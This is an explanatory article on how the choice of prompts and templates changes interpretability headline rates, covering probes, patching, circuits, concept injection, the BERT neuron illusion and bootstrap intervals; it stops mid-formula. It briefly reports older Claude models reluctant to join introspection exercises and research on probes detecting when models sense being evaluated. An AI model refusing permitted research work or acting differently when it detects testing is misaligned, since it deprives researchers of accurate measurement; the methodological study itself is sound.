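# How the choice of prompts changes interpretability results: bootstrap intervals and reanalysis across prompt sets

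## What is a headline rate, and where do prompts enter an interpretability experiment?

Interpretability research studies how a neural network turns its input into its output. Researchers who study large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, try to find which internal parts carry a piece of information and which produce a given behaviour. They usually run the model on a set of prompts, measure or alter something inside it, and summarise the results in a headline rate, a single number such as the accuracy of a classifier or the share of trials on which an intervention worked.

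A different reasonable choice of prompts might have given a different number. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, put this concern ahead of all their other principles. They argue that before inferring any mechanism, researchers should ask how much of their interpretation depends on how they took the measurement. To see where prompts enter an experiment, readers need to know a little about the basic methods.

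### The basic methods and their numbers

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called activations. After the last layer, it gives each possible next token a score called a logit, with higher logits for more probable tokens. For example, given the text "The Colosseum is in", a competent model gives "Rome" a higher logit than "Paris".

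Activations are lists of numbers, so researchers can treat them as points in a high-dimensional space and use a direction in that space to represent a concept. They usually find this direction by running the model on prompts that involve the concept and prompts that do not, averaging the activations in each group, and subtracting one average from the other. A single pair of prompts can also be enough. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, made an "all caps" direction by subtracting the activations on a control prompt from those on a prompt containing text in capitals. Researchers can get a headline rate from a direction only by using it to classify prompts or to change the model's behaviour.

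A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. For example, one might train a probe to tell activations on prompts that the model refuses from activations on prompts that it answers. The headline number is the probe's accuracy on prompts held out of training, or its AUROC, which is the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as its running example. According to the paper, an accurate probe supports the claim that refusal is decodable from a layer, but not that the layer computes refusal.

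Showing that the model depends on something requires an intervention. The standard one is activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain with two landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite the activations of one component with the saved ones.
3. Check how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris", and repeat for the other components.

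The swap matters at components that process the landmark or recall its location. The number is the patching effect, which *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) defines as the gap in performance between the same run with and without the patch. A common measure of performance is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome".

A circuit is a small part of the model's computational graph that, according to the researchers who found it, carries out a task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, looked for one in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. The circuit they found consists of 26 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. To test it,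 they replaced the activations of every head outside the circuit with averages taken over similar sentences with unrelated names, so that only the circuit still had information about who was who. The whole model favored the right name by an average logit difference of 3.56, and the circuit alone came within 0.46 of that, or 87% of the full performance. How closely the circuit matches the whole model is called its faithfulness. Other papers compute faithfulness differently. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, count the share of prompts on which the circuit and the whole model give different outputs.

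Steering means adding a direction, multiplied by some strength, to the model's activations while it responds. For a refusal direction, the headline rate would be the share of requests the model refuses with steering, compared with the share it refuses without steering.

In concept injection, researchers steer a model and ask it about its own state. Lindsey built directions for 50 words, told Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into them, and asked whether they detected one. A trial succeeded if the model said yes and then correctly named the concept. Another language model graded the answers. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and steering strength.

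### Items, templates and the three uses of prompts

Wang and colleagues generated their sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. A template is the fixed wording around the part that varies (some papers call it a wrapper or a framing). The part that varies is the item, which in the sentence above is the pair of names together with the store and the drink. The prompt set is all the experiment's items in their templates. GPT-2 small's average of 3.56 comes from 100,000 such examples, so it covers many items but only 15 templates.

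Researchers use prompts to build the instrument, to test it, and to get an answer from the model. Another of Lindsey's experiments keeps these uses quite separate. He tested whether a model can tell an injected concept from the text it is given.

To build the concept directions, he ran the model on "Tell me about {word}", recorded the activations just before the reply, and subtracted the average over 100 other words. Prompts used to build a direction or find a circuit are called the contrast set. He then injected the directions while the model processed unrelated sentences, such as one about an old clock ticking on a wall. The 50 pairings of a sentence with a concept make up the scoring set, the separate prompts on which researchers test the finished direction, probe or circuit. He placed each sentence within a request, called the eliciting wording, which read "Tell me what word you think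 about when you read the line below" and included an order to answer immediately. In a parallel run, he asked the model to repeat the line instead. The model had to name the concept in one run and copy the sentence correctly in the other.

Changing any one of these three alone can alter the result. The method can't pick out what the prompts in the contrast set have in common. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", which finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden but misses any that handle political leaders in general. The choice of items in the scoring set also matters. When Lindsey repeated the detection experiment with different categories of words, Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". He also mentions that deleting "Answer immediately" from the eliciting wording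 substantially reduced the Opus models' performance, though he offers this as an anecdote and gives no figure.

Not every experiment has three separate sets of prompts. A probe can use activations from text that the model never replies to. In the indirect-object task, the unfinished sentence both serves as the test case and elicits the answer. Wang and colleagues used the same 15 templates to find their circuit and to score it, so their 87% measures how well the circuit works on new names in those templates.

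### Existence, rate and comparison

Such an experiment can produce three kinds of claim. An existence claim is that a mechanism occurs on some prompts. A rate claim is that it occurs on, say, 40% of prompts. A comparison claim is that it occurs more often in model A than in model B.

A few prompts can show that an effect exists, provided that controls rule out mundane explanations. In the detection experiment, nothing in the text hinted at the injected word, so a model that names it repeatedly is unlikely to be guessing. In 100 trials without injection, the production models never claimed to detect a thought. To test whether injection simply makes a model say yes, Lindsey also injected the same directions during unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The rate of yes answers did not rise. People can still dispute whether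 "introspection" is the right name for this behavior, but a thousand more trials with the same question would add little to the evidence that it occurs.

They would not help a rate claim much either, though for a different reason. A rate also covers prompts that nobody ran, so the prompts that were run have to represent them. The trials used 50 different words, which can represent other words, but they all asked the same question, which can represent only itself. Lindsey tried some other questions on Opus 4.1. When he reworded the last line to let the model talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, the model detected the injection on 18% of 50 trials. When he dropped the explanation of the experiment and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 trials in 50 suggested introspective awareness. The existence claim still holds, but the rate is about 20%, 18% or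 4%, depending on the question.

Comparing models requires everything that a rate requires, plus prompts that do not happen to suit one of the models. Lindsey tested nine production models and ranked Opus 4 and 4.1 first. He also found that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and that variants trained to avoid refusals did better. A low score on this question may therefore reflect either a missing ability or an unwillingness to take part, and a question that provoked less reluctance in the older models might bring the scores closer together. There is some evidence that the top of the ranking depends less on the question, because Opus 4 and 4.1 also scored high on two plainer questions of the type "What are you thinking about?", as did Sonnet 4. These questions are an easier test, however, since a model can pass just by saying the injected word.

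The distinction between the three claims differs from the one between correlation and causation, which gets more attention in the methodological literature. Joshi and colleagues sort evidence into associations, interventions and counterfactuals, and ask which of these a claim requires. An experiment can fully meet that standard and still cover only five prompts. They also point out that an intervention that changes refusal under the tested conditions does not justify expecting the same effect on novel jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

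Many interpretability researchers would object that they only claimed to show that something can happen. They have a case, because showing that doesn't require a random sample. Wang and colleagues compare their work to the study of model organisms in biology, where close attention to one species yields insights that apply well beyond it. Lindsey calls his result on telling thoughts from text "an existence proof of the introspective capability, rather than a statement about its generality". Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching results are not evidence about behaviour outside the prompt distributions used.

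But papers also report percentages and rankings, and readers, and sometimes the researchers themselves, treat these as more than existence proofs. In the overview of his results, Lindsey goes from ranking Claude models to suggesting that introspection "is aided by overall improvements in model intelligence". That suggestion both compares models and describes a trend, although he adds that performance among the remaining models does not track capability closely.

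Nobody has measured well how common such stretching is. The closest attempt is a pilot audit by Joshi and colleagues of 186 claims from 50 papers. In 53.5% of the claims (95% interval roughly 44% to 63%), the language allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported. The figure falls to 47.0% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" are excused. Joshi and colleagues chose to score what a skimming reader or a policy-maker might take away, regardless of what the researchers meant, and they used language models to annotate the claims. They list generalising findings beyond a single distribution as a recurring pattern, but they counted causal overreach and have no separate tally for overreach about prompts. The audit therefore makes the worry about readers plausible but doesn't show how common the problem is.

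### The share of which prompts?

Every rate claim is about a wider collection of prompts, called the target population, and treats the tested prompts as a sample from it. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that describing a single model requires no population, but a general conclusion requires a sample that represents the population of interest. Interpretability researchers seldom say what their population is, he argues, so when someone finds a circuit in GPT-2, it is unclear which other models should have it. He adds in a footnote that the same problem arises for prompts.

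Méloux and colleagues put the prompt version into statistical terms for circuits. The importance of a connection in the network varies from prompt to prompt. The quantity that researchers want is its average over the whole population of prompts, which they cannot run, so they compute the average over a finite dataset and use that as an estimate. The same holds for a success rate. Let s(x) be 1 if the intervention works on prompt x and 0 if it fails. Then

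headline rate = [s(x₁) + s(x₂) + … + s(xₙ)] / n,

where x₁ to xₙ are the prompts tested, while the claim concerns the average of s(x) over the target population. The first number is a guide to the second only to the extent that the tested prompts represent that population.

Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small prefers the right name on 99.3% of 100,000 examples generated from 15 templates. If the target population is the set of sentences those templates can generate, which is a legitimate choice, 100,000 examples give an almost exact estimate. If it is English sentences that call for an indirect object, the sample is 15 wordings, all by the same few people. Another result in the paper suggests how much the wording could matter. Using what they had learned about the circuit, Wang and colleagues added a sentence like "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, so that both names appeared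 twice. The model then preferred the wrong name on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. Neither figure estimates GPT-2 small's error rate on ordinary English, since the higher one comes from prompts designed to cause errors and the lower one from only 15 templates.

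## Why can the same experiment give a different rate on different prompts?

Two prompt sets can give different rates by chance alone, even if researchers drew both from the same population. The sets may also represent different populations without anyone noticing, because their wording or format differs or because someone dropped some of the prompts. Running more prompts of the same kind reduces the chance variation but doesn't remove the differences between populations.

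### Few items

Suppose an intervention works on 40% of the items in a population. A researcher who draws n items at random will get a rate that varies around 40% with a standard deviation of √(0.4 × 0.6 / n). This standard deviation is about 15 percentage points with 10 items, 5 with 100 and 1.5 with 1,000.

Lindsey reports rates of 18% and 4% for two wordings of the detection question, with 50 trials per wording. If the trials were independent and the wording made no difference, a gap at least that wide would still occur by chance about one time in twenty. The wording probably did matter, but 50 trials each are too few to say by how much.

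Chance also affects the contrast set. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) studies automatic circuit-finding methods, which keep the edges (connections between components) with the largest average importance over the prompts. Another batch of prompts from the same source can therefore give a different circuit. Wu and colleagues call this resampling variance.

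### Prompts from one template behave alike

Suppose a researcher writes five templates and makes ten prompts from each. The intervention succeeds on 9 of 10 prompts in each of two templates and on 2 of 10 in each of the other three. The overall success rate is (9 + 9 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 50 = 24/50 = 48%. A colleague who tested the same intervention on the same model, but wrote four templates of the more successful kind and one of the other, would get (9 + 9 + 9 + 9 + 2) / 50 = 38/50 = 76%.

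Fifty independent prompts, each with a 48% chance of success, would rarely produce the first researcher's results. A given group of ten would have at least 9 successes less than 1% of the time. But prompts from one template share most of their words, so if one works, the others probably will too. Even with 1,000 prompts per template, the two researchers would report 48% and 76% if each template's success rate stayed the same.

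To see how far apart such results can lie, suppose that half of all suitable templates succeed on 90% of prompts and the other half on 20%. The true average is then 55%. A researcher who draws five templates at random can expect the following, ignoring chance in the items:

| Templates of the successful kind | Headline rate | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 3% |
| 1 | 34% | 16% |
| 2 | 48% | 31% |
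| 3 | 62% | 31% |
| 4 | 76% | 16% |
| 5 | 90% | 3% |

More than a third of such researchers would miss the true average by 21 points or more. The templates' success rates have a standard deviation of 35 points, so the average of five templates has a standard deviation of 35/√5, or about 15.7 points. Chance variation in the ten prompts per template raises this to 16.4. Making 100 prompts from each of the five templates would only lower it to 15.7, while spreading the original 50 prompts over 50 templates, one prompt in each, would lower it to 7. An interval around the 48% therefore has to account for the number of templates as well as the number of prompts.

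### A score as a sum of effects

Most experiments vary models as well as templates and items. To keep the sources of variation apart, statisticians write the score of one model on one prompt as a sum:

score = overall mean + model effect + template effect + item effect + interactions + residual

The overall mean is the average over all models, templates and items. The model effect is how far a particular model lies above or below that mean, which is what a comparison of models is meant to estimate. The template effect is how much easier or harder a template is for all models alike, and the item effect is defined the same way for items. An interaction is a departure from the sum of these effects for a particular combination, for example when one template suits one model unusually well. The residual is whatever remains, such as randomness in the sampled answers. If each score can only be 0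 or 1, statisticians often write the sum for the log-odds of success instead, but the effects have the same roles.

A researcher then averages a model's scores over T templates and I items, with every item in every template. Writing V for the variance of each term, the terms contribute this much error to the average:

| Term | Error variance | What shrinks it | Does it affect a comparison of two models on the same prompts? |
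|---|---|---|---|
| Template | V / T | Only more templates | No |
| Template-by-model | V / T | Only more templates | Yes |
| Item | V / I | Only more items | No |
| Item-by-model | V / I | Only more items | Yes |
| Template-by-item | V / (T × I) | More of either | No |
| Residual | V / (T × I) | More of either | Yes |

The template effect cancels when two models are compared, because a hard template lowers both scores by the same amount, but the template-by-model interaction remains. Say model A succeeds on 90% of prompts in one template and 40% in another, while model B succeeds on 60% and 70%. A paper using only the first template would put A ahead by 30 points, and one using only the second would put B ahead by 30. Averaged over both templates, each model scores 65%. Reluctance like that Lindsey noticed in some older Claude models could produce such an interaction if one question triggered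 it and another did not.

In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) found a strong interaction of this kind in research on evaluation awareness, which looks for signs in a model's activations that it detects being tested. Noël wrote six framings that announce an evaluation and six that suggest ordinary use, and put identical tasks inside all of them. For each of the 36 pairs of framings, Noël built a direction in each of four Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Noël tested all the directions on the same 400 prompts, which gave one ranking of the four models for each pair.

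The rankings hardly agreed. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.066. Its median was 0.740 in simulated experiments of the same shape with a real difference between the models. For a given pair of framings, the trend with model size was largely the same on both halves of the test items (a reliability of 0.874), so chance in the items does not explain the disagreement. The variance of the template-by-model interaction was 13.4 times that of the item-by-model interaction, so adding items would do little to make the ranking more certain.

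These results come from four models and from framings that one researcher designed. A less varied set of framings might have produced more agreement. Noël responds that two earlier studies, each with its own wording, reported trends of opposite sign, and that both results fall within the range of the 36 pairs.

### Language as a fixed effect

Psychologists argued about this problem decades before it arose for language models. To test whether people read nouns faster than verbs, a psychologist has to pick some nouns and some verbs. In 1973 Herbert Clark pointed out that his colleagues treated their participants as a sample of people in general, but analysed the words as if they were the only words that existed. He called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. In statistics, a fixed effect belongs to the particular cases in the study, while a random effect belongs to cases that stand for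 a larger population. Wolsiefer and colleagues explain that when researchers treat their stimuli as fixed, the results generalise only to new participants who see exactly the same stimuli.

Ignoring this can produce many false findings. Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments on words and applied the usual significance tests. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for chance in the choice of only the participants or only the words could give false positives at least ten times as often as intended.

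The same problem arises with stimuli other than words. Wells and Windschitl (1999) argued that researchers need several instances of a category whenever the instances might differ from one another. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, discuss studies that use photographs of particular Black and white people to represent whole groups. They recommend a mixed model, a regression that estimates how much scores vary between participants and between stimuli, and treats both as sources of uncertainty. In an interpretability experiment, the models correspond to the participants, and the templates and items correspond to the photographs.

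Some psychologists thought their colleagues had applied Clark's point too mechanically, and Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999) wrote in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* that misconceptions about it were common. If an experiment carefully matches the items across conditions, or rotates the same items through every condition, differences between items no longer bias the comparison much, and the ordinary test over participants can be enough. Giving every model the same prompts similarly removes the template and item effects from the table above. But matching protects the comparison only on those particular items, and other items might still give a different answer.

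Yarkoni (2020), in *The generalizability crisis*, extended the criticism to everything researchers want to generalise over, including tasks and research sites. He argues that psychologists state their hypotheses in broad verbal terms but fit statistical models that cover only the particular stimuli and tasks they used. The resulting p-values therefore provide little evidence about the broad claim. The statistician Andrew Gelman wrote in *"The Generalizability Crisis" in the human sciences* that he agreed with practically all of Yarkoni's paper.

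Lakens, Tunç and Tunç (2022), in *There is no generalizability crisis*, reject the diagnosis. They argue that nobody can sample from the universe of all possible ways to measure a psychological concept, because nobody can define that universe. They also deny that a concept is nothing more than the collection of its measurements. In their view, researchers can already evaluate how far a theory generalises through the established practices of trying to falsify or confirm it.

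The objection also applies to templates. No list exists of all the ways to ask a model whether it notices something unusual, and five templates written by one research group are not a random sample of them. A variance estimated from those five describes the kind of template that group tends to write. Still, researchers can often name a narrower population and sample from it, such as the requests that users sent to a chatbot last month. When they can't, they can try to falsify the claim by looking for a reasonable wording that makes the effect disappear. Lakens and colleagues' argument doesn't justify reporting a percentage from a single template, because a percentage needs a population even when nobody can define one.

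### Templates that engage different mechanisms

Changing the template can change which parts of the network perform the task, in addition to raising or lowering the score as the additive model assumes. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts for the same task in several templates and found a separate circuit for each prompt. One of the tasks was subject-verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The book on the table" with a singular verb and "The books on the table" with a plural one. They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number found in either.

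In GPT-2 small, the templates for subject-verb agreement fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between the two. Wu and colleagues also found that circuits depended on the template in two other tasks and in Pythia-160M, another small model.

Two groups of circuits with low overlap may still solve the task by the same method, because the same calculation could run through different components. But low overlap can affect the reported rate. If a researcher disables edges that only one group of templates uses, the model may fail on that group and perform normally on the other. If half the prompts come from each group, the intervention then works on about 50% of prompts, although it works on nearly all of one group and almost none of the other. Averaging edge scores over both groups can also produce a circuit that describes neither group well.

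### Neuron 221 in BERT

An early warning of this sort came from research on what single neurons represent. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on 624,712 sentences from four sources. BERT's final layer represents each sentence with 768 numbers, and they treated each number as a neuron. To find out what a neuron encodes, they read the ten sentences that activated it most, a common method at the time.

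The sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly in a set of Quora questions all asked about the meaning of a song. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described a historical event, and those from a collection of online novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who looked at only one of these sources would have found a neat interpretation of the neuron.

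The annotators read 87 sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets came from a neuron and which were random. Two of them read each set, and the results were as follows:

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 27 of 33 (82%) |
| Sentences drawn at random | 4 of 29 (14%) |

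Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four sources. The patterns were real properties of the sentences, but random directions produced them as often as neurons did.

"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" gives three reasons. First, the text sources occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the most extreme sentences in a given direction come from a different region for each source. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together, so sentences at the edge of a region tend to resemble each other whatever the direction encodes. Third, people see patterns that are not there. Some annotators reported about one pattern for every two directions, while another reported more than one per direction.

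Most of the apparent meaning of directions in BERT was specific to one source of sentences, but some of it was general. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences into five groups by how strongly they activated a neuron, and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. This pattern held within a single source for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, and in all four sources for only 1.9%, which is still far more than chance would produce.

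Later papers have mostly cited this result without testing it, and there seems to be no full rerun on newer models. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) cites it as a reason to be wary of inferring a neuron's meaning from dataset sentences. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) comes closer to testing it. It studies neurons that promote one particular next token and argues that these should behave more consistently than the neurons in BERT. The prompts that activated them most came from at least two parts of the Pile, a large and varied text collection. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum activation only in some contexts, and it did not examine lower activations.

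### Surface features that track the label

Bolukbasi and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to identify a sentence's source from BERT's activations, and it was highly accurate. So if all the positive examples come from one source and all the negative ones from another, a probe can score well just by recognising the source.

In Noël's scoring set of 400 prompts, those labelled as tests are synthetic multiple-choice questions, while those labelled as deployment are real user requests. Noël found that surface form alone largely separates the two classes, and that a direction with no information about evaluation still reproduced a substantial part of the published scores.

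Length can have the same effect as format. Suppose a probe responds only to the length of a prompt. If 90% of the test prompts in a set are long and 90% of the ordinary ones are short, the probe classifies 90% of the prompts correctly. On another set, in which half the prompts of each class are long, its accuracy falls to 50%. Adding items to the first set would not reveal the flaw, and neither would adding templates with the same difference in length, because averaging doesn't remove an error in the overall mean. Researchers have to break the link between length or format and the label, for example by writing test and ordinary prompts in the same format.

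### Dropped prompts and chosen examples

Researchers may keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly, since patching cannot show how a model recalls that the Colosseum is in Rome if the model does not recall it. But this filter changes the target population, and does so differently for each model.

Suppose model A answers 60 of 100 prompts correctly and model B answers 90. Patching changes A's answer on 45 of its 60 correct prompts and B's on 54 of its 90. Among correctly answered prompts, the rate is 75% for A and 60% for B. Among all 100 prompts, it is 45% for A and 54% for B, so the ranking reverses. Both rates are valid, but they measure different things, and a reader can only tell which one a paper used if it reports how many prompts it dropped. Using only the prompts that both models answer correctly would make the first comparison fairer.

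Keeping prompts because the effect appeared on them is harder to defend. In the five-template example, a researcher might decide that the three weak templates "don't elicit the behaviour" and drop them. The rate would rise from 48% to 90% (18 of 20).

Psychologists have studied this kind of exclusion. *Standard experimental paradigm designs and data exclusion practices in cognitive psychology* concludes that exclusion rules are often necessary but can inadvertently make results less general. Choosing which stimuli to include gives researchers similar freedom. *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets* discusses experiments on spoken words, where researchers must select stimuli from a much larger pool, and counts this choice among the flexible decisions that can lead to false positives.

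Choosing a template after seeing the results inflates the reported rate even when all the templates are equally good. Suppose each of five templates has a true success rate of 50%, and a researcher tries ten prompts in each. On average, the best of the five will succeed on 6.8 of its ten prompts. If the researcher reports only that template, the published rate will be about 68%, although the expected rate on new items is still 50%.

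The choice of framings can also change the direction of a trend. The correlation between a model's score and its size was positive for 21 of Noël's 36 pairs of framings and negative for the other 15. A researcher who tried a few pairs and published only one could have reported either a positive or a negative correlation.

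## How is a bootstrap confidence interval over prompts computed, and what does it cover?

In the last section's example, an intervention worked on 48% of 50 prompts, ten from each of five templates. A 95% confidence interval puts a range around that figure. The 95% means that if the researcher repeated the experiment many times on newly sampled prompts and computed an interval each time, 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate in the target population. The share that actually do is called the coverage, and for intervals over prompts it can fall far below 95%.

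The bootstrap computes an interval by resampling the prompts the researcher already has. It needs no formula for the statistic, so the same few lines of code work for a success rate, an AUROC or a circuit's faithfulness.

### The algorithm

1. Run the experiment once and save the score of each of the N prompts.
2. Draw N prompts at random from those N, with replacement. Some will come up twice or more, and others not at all.
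3. Recompute the headline rate on this resample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Sort the results and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the interval.

The model runs only in step 1, so for a simple rate the remaining steps take seconds. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) recommends 1,000 resamples for a rough interval and 10,000 when accuracy matters. Extra resamples only reduce the randomness from resampling, and don't make up for having few prompts.

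The statistician Bradley Efron introduced the bootstrap in 1979. If researchers could draw thousands of prompt sets from the target population and run the experiment on each, they could measure directly how much the rate varies from draw to draw. They have only one prompt set, so the bootstrap treats that set as the population and draws new sets from it. Hesterberg compares this to the familiar step of replacing an unknown standard deviation with an estimate, except that the bootstrap replaces the whole population with an estimate.

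The resampled rates centre on the observed 48%, not the true rate, so the bootstrap can indicate how far off the 48% might be but can't improve it. Researchers should normally redraw the data in the same way they first drew it. Someone who wrote five templates and filled each one with ten items did not draw 50 separate prompts, so they should not normally resample the prompts as if they had.

### Percentile and bias-corrected intervals

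The interval in step 5 is called the percentile interval. It works less well when the statistic's distribution is lopsided, as with an AUROC of 0.97, which can fall much further than it can rise.

In 1987 Efron published a correction known as BCa, for "bias-corrected and accelerated". It uses the same resamples but reads off different percentiles:

lower percentile = Φ(z₀ + (z₀ − 1.96) / (1 − a(z₀ − 1.96)))

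upper percentile = Φ(z₀ + (z₀ + 1.96) / (1 − a(z₀ + 1.96)))

Here Φ(z) is the share of the standard normal distribution below z. The bias term, z₀, is the z-value for the share of resampled results below the observed one. The acceleration term, a, measures how the spread of the statistic changes with its value, and software usually estimates it by leaving out one prompt at a time. If z₀ and a are both zero, the formulas give the ordinary 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

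If 56% of the resampled results lie below the observed one and a is zero, then z₀ is 0.15 and the interval runs from the 4.9th to the 98.8th percentile. The interval shifts upward because a statistic that tends to come out too low on a resample probably also came out too low on the original sample. For a success rate near 50%, BCa changes the interval little. Hesterberg notes that BCa also doesn't fix the bootstrap's tendency to give intervals that are too narrow when the sample is small.

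### Differences and repeated runs

When two models, or two conditions of one model, have run on the same prompts, the researcher should use a paired bootstrap, which draws each prompt together with both of its scores and computes the difference on every resample. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 requests with steering and 50 without. It refuses 48 in both conditions, 12 only with steering and 2 only without. Redrawing the two sets of scores separately gives an interval of about −4 to 24 percentage points for the difference, while redrawing them in pairs gives about 3 to 17 points. The paired interval is narrower because the model usually refuses the same requests in both conditions, and the variation they share cancels out of the difference.

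The bootstrap also has to keep repeated runs of one prompt together. If a researcher runs 50 prompts 20 times each, there are 1,000 answers but only 50 prompts. Treating the answers as independent would put a margin of about 3 points around a rate of 48%. If every prompt produced the same result all 20 times, the correct margin would be about 14 points, the same as for 50 single runs. To avoid this error, the researcher can average the runs of each prompt first and then redraw the averages.

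*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calculates how much repeating each question reduces the variance of the overall score. If the questions' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, asking each question twice cuts the variance by a third, and asking it four times cuts it by half. Repetition can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. When the answer is a single token, researchers can reach that limit without repetition by recording the probability that the model gives to the right token. Logit differences in patching experiments also contain no randomness from sampled answers.

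Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, just to reduce this noise. In one of his examples, removing all randomness makes the model always succeed on questions where its chance of success was above one half and always fail on the rest, which triples the variance between questions.

### Five templates, two intervals

The 48% in the example comes from 24 successes in 50 prompts. If all 50 prompts count as independent, each resample is 50 draws with replacement from the 24 successes and 26 failures. Across resamples, the 2.5th percentile is 17 successes and the 97.5th is 31, so the 95% interval is 34% to 62%.

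A cluster bootstrap redraws whole templates instead. Each resample consists of five templates drawn with replacement, and each template brings all its prompts and therefore its success rate of 90% or 20%. Only six results are possible:

| Draws that land on a successful template | Rate on the resample | Share of resamples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 7.8% |
| 1 | 34% | 25.9% |
| 2 | 48% | 34.6% |
| 3 | 62% | 23.0% |
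| 4 | 76% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 90% | 1.0% |

The lower end of the interval is 20%, the lowest possible result, because more than 2.5% of resamples give it. The upper end is 76%, because 91.3% of resamples give 62% or less, which is short of the required 97.5%, and 99.0% give 76% or less. This interval is twice as wide as the first one.

Redrawing the ten prompts within each chosen template as well would widen the interval slightly, but it would count the chance variation from those prompts twice, because the templates' observed rates already include it. If the same ten items appeared in all five templates, the items would be a second kind of cluster, and the researcher would have to redraw them too.

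In the last section's imagined population, half the templates are successful and the true average is 55%. Leaving aside chance in the items, the interval that treats prompts as independent contains 55% only if the researcher draws two or three successful templates out of five, which has a probability of 62.5%. The cluster bootstrap interval misses 55% only if all five templates are of the same kind, so its coverage is 94%.

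### Why five clusters are too few

That 94% depends on the population. Suppose that only a fifth of suitable templates are successful, so that the true average is 34%. A researcher who draws five templates will get five weak ones 33% of the time. Every bootstrap resample will then contain five identical rates, and the interval will run from 20% to 20%. This misses the true average, so the cluster bootstrap's coverage is at best about two thirds.

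Five templates are too few to show which of the two populations they came from. The chance of drawing exactly two successful templates among the five is 31% from the first population and 20% from the second. The cluster bootstrap only redraws the sampled templates, so it leaves out any kind of template that the sample lacks.

Small samples also make the interval too narrow in a more predictable way. According to Hesterberg, the bootstrap's standard error for an average is too small by a factor of √((n − 1)/n), where n is the number of templates, and the percentile interval, unlike the ordinary t interval, doesn't account for uncertainty in that standard error. With five templates, these two effects make the interval only 63% as wide as the t interval. Even if the templates' success rates were normally distributed, a nominal 95% interval would then cover the true mean about 85% of the time.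 With 20 templates, it would do so about 93% of the time.

The t interval for the five template rates is 48% ± 2.78 × 17.1 points, or roughly 0% to 96%. It is also inexact, because rates of 90% and 20% are far from normally distributed, but it better shows how little we can learn about a population of templates from five of them.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the coverage on real data. The problems came from GSM-Symbolic, a collection of school maths problems in which each template has many versions with different details. Qiu had a small maths model answer a large pool of these problems many times, and took its score on the whole pool as the truth. Qiu then repeatedly drew 100 problems from the pool, spread over more or fewer templates, and computed two intervals each time:

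| Templates × problems per template | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, problems treated as independent | Coverage, cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The interval that ignores templates stayed about 13.5 points wide throughout, while the true spread more than tripled. The cluster bootstrap did much better, but with ten templates it still missed the true value about three times as often as it should. The ten templates were split among three difficulty levels, so each level had only three or four.

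The cluster bootstrap's coverage fell when there were fewer clusters. Qiu also used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks taken from 12 software projects, and drew 40 tasks at a time, with the projects as clusters. Coverage was 91% with eight projects, 82% with four and 53% with two. With one project it was zero, because redrawing a single cluster always gives the same sample.

Nothing in the sample can repair this, so Qiu takes the missing information from elsewhere. The remedy is to compute the interval as if the problems were independent, and then multiply its width by

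√(1 + (V − 1)ρ),

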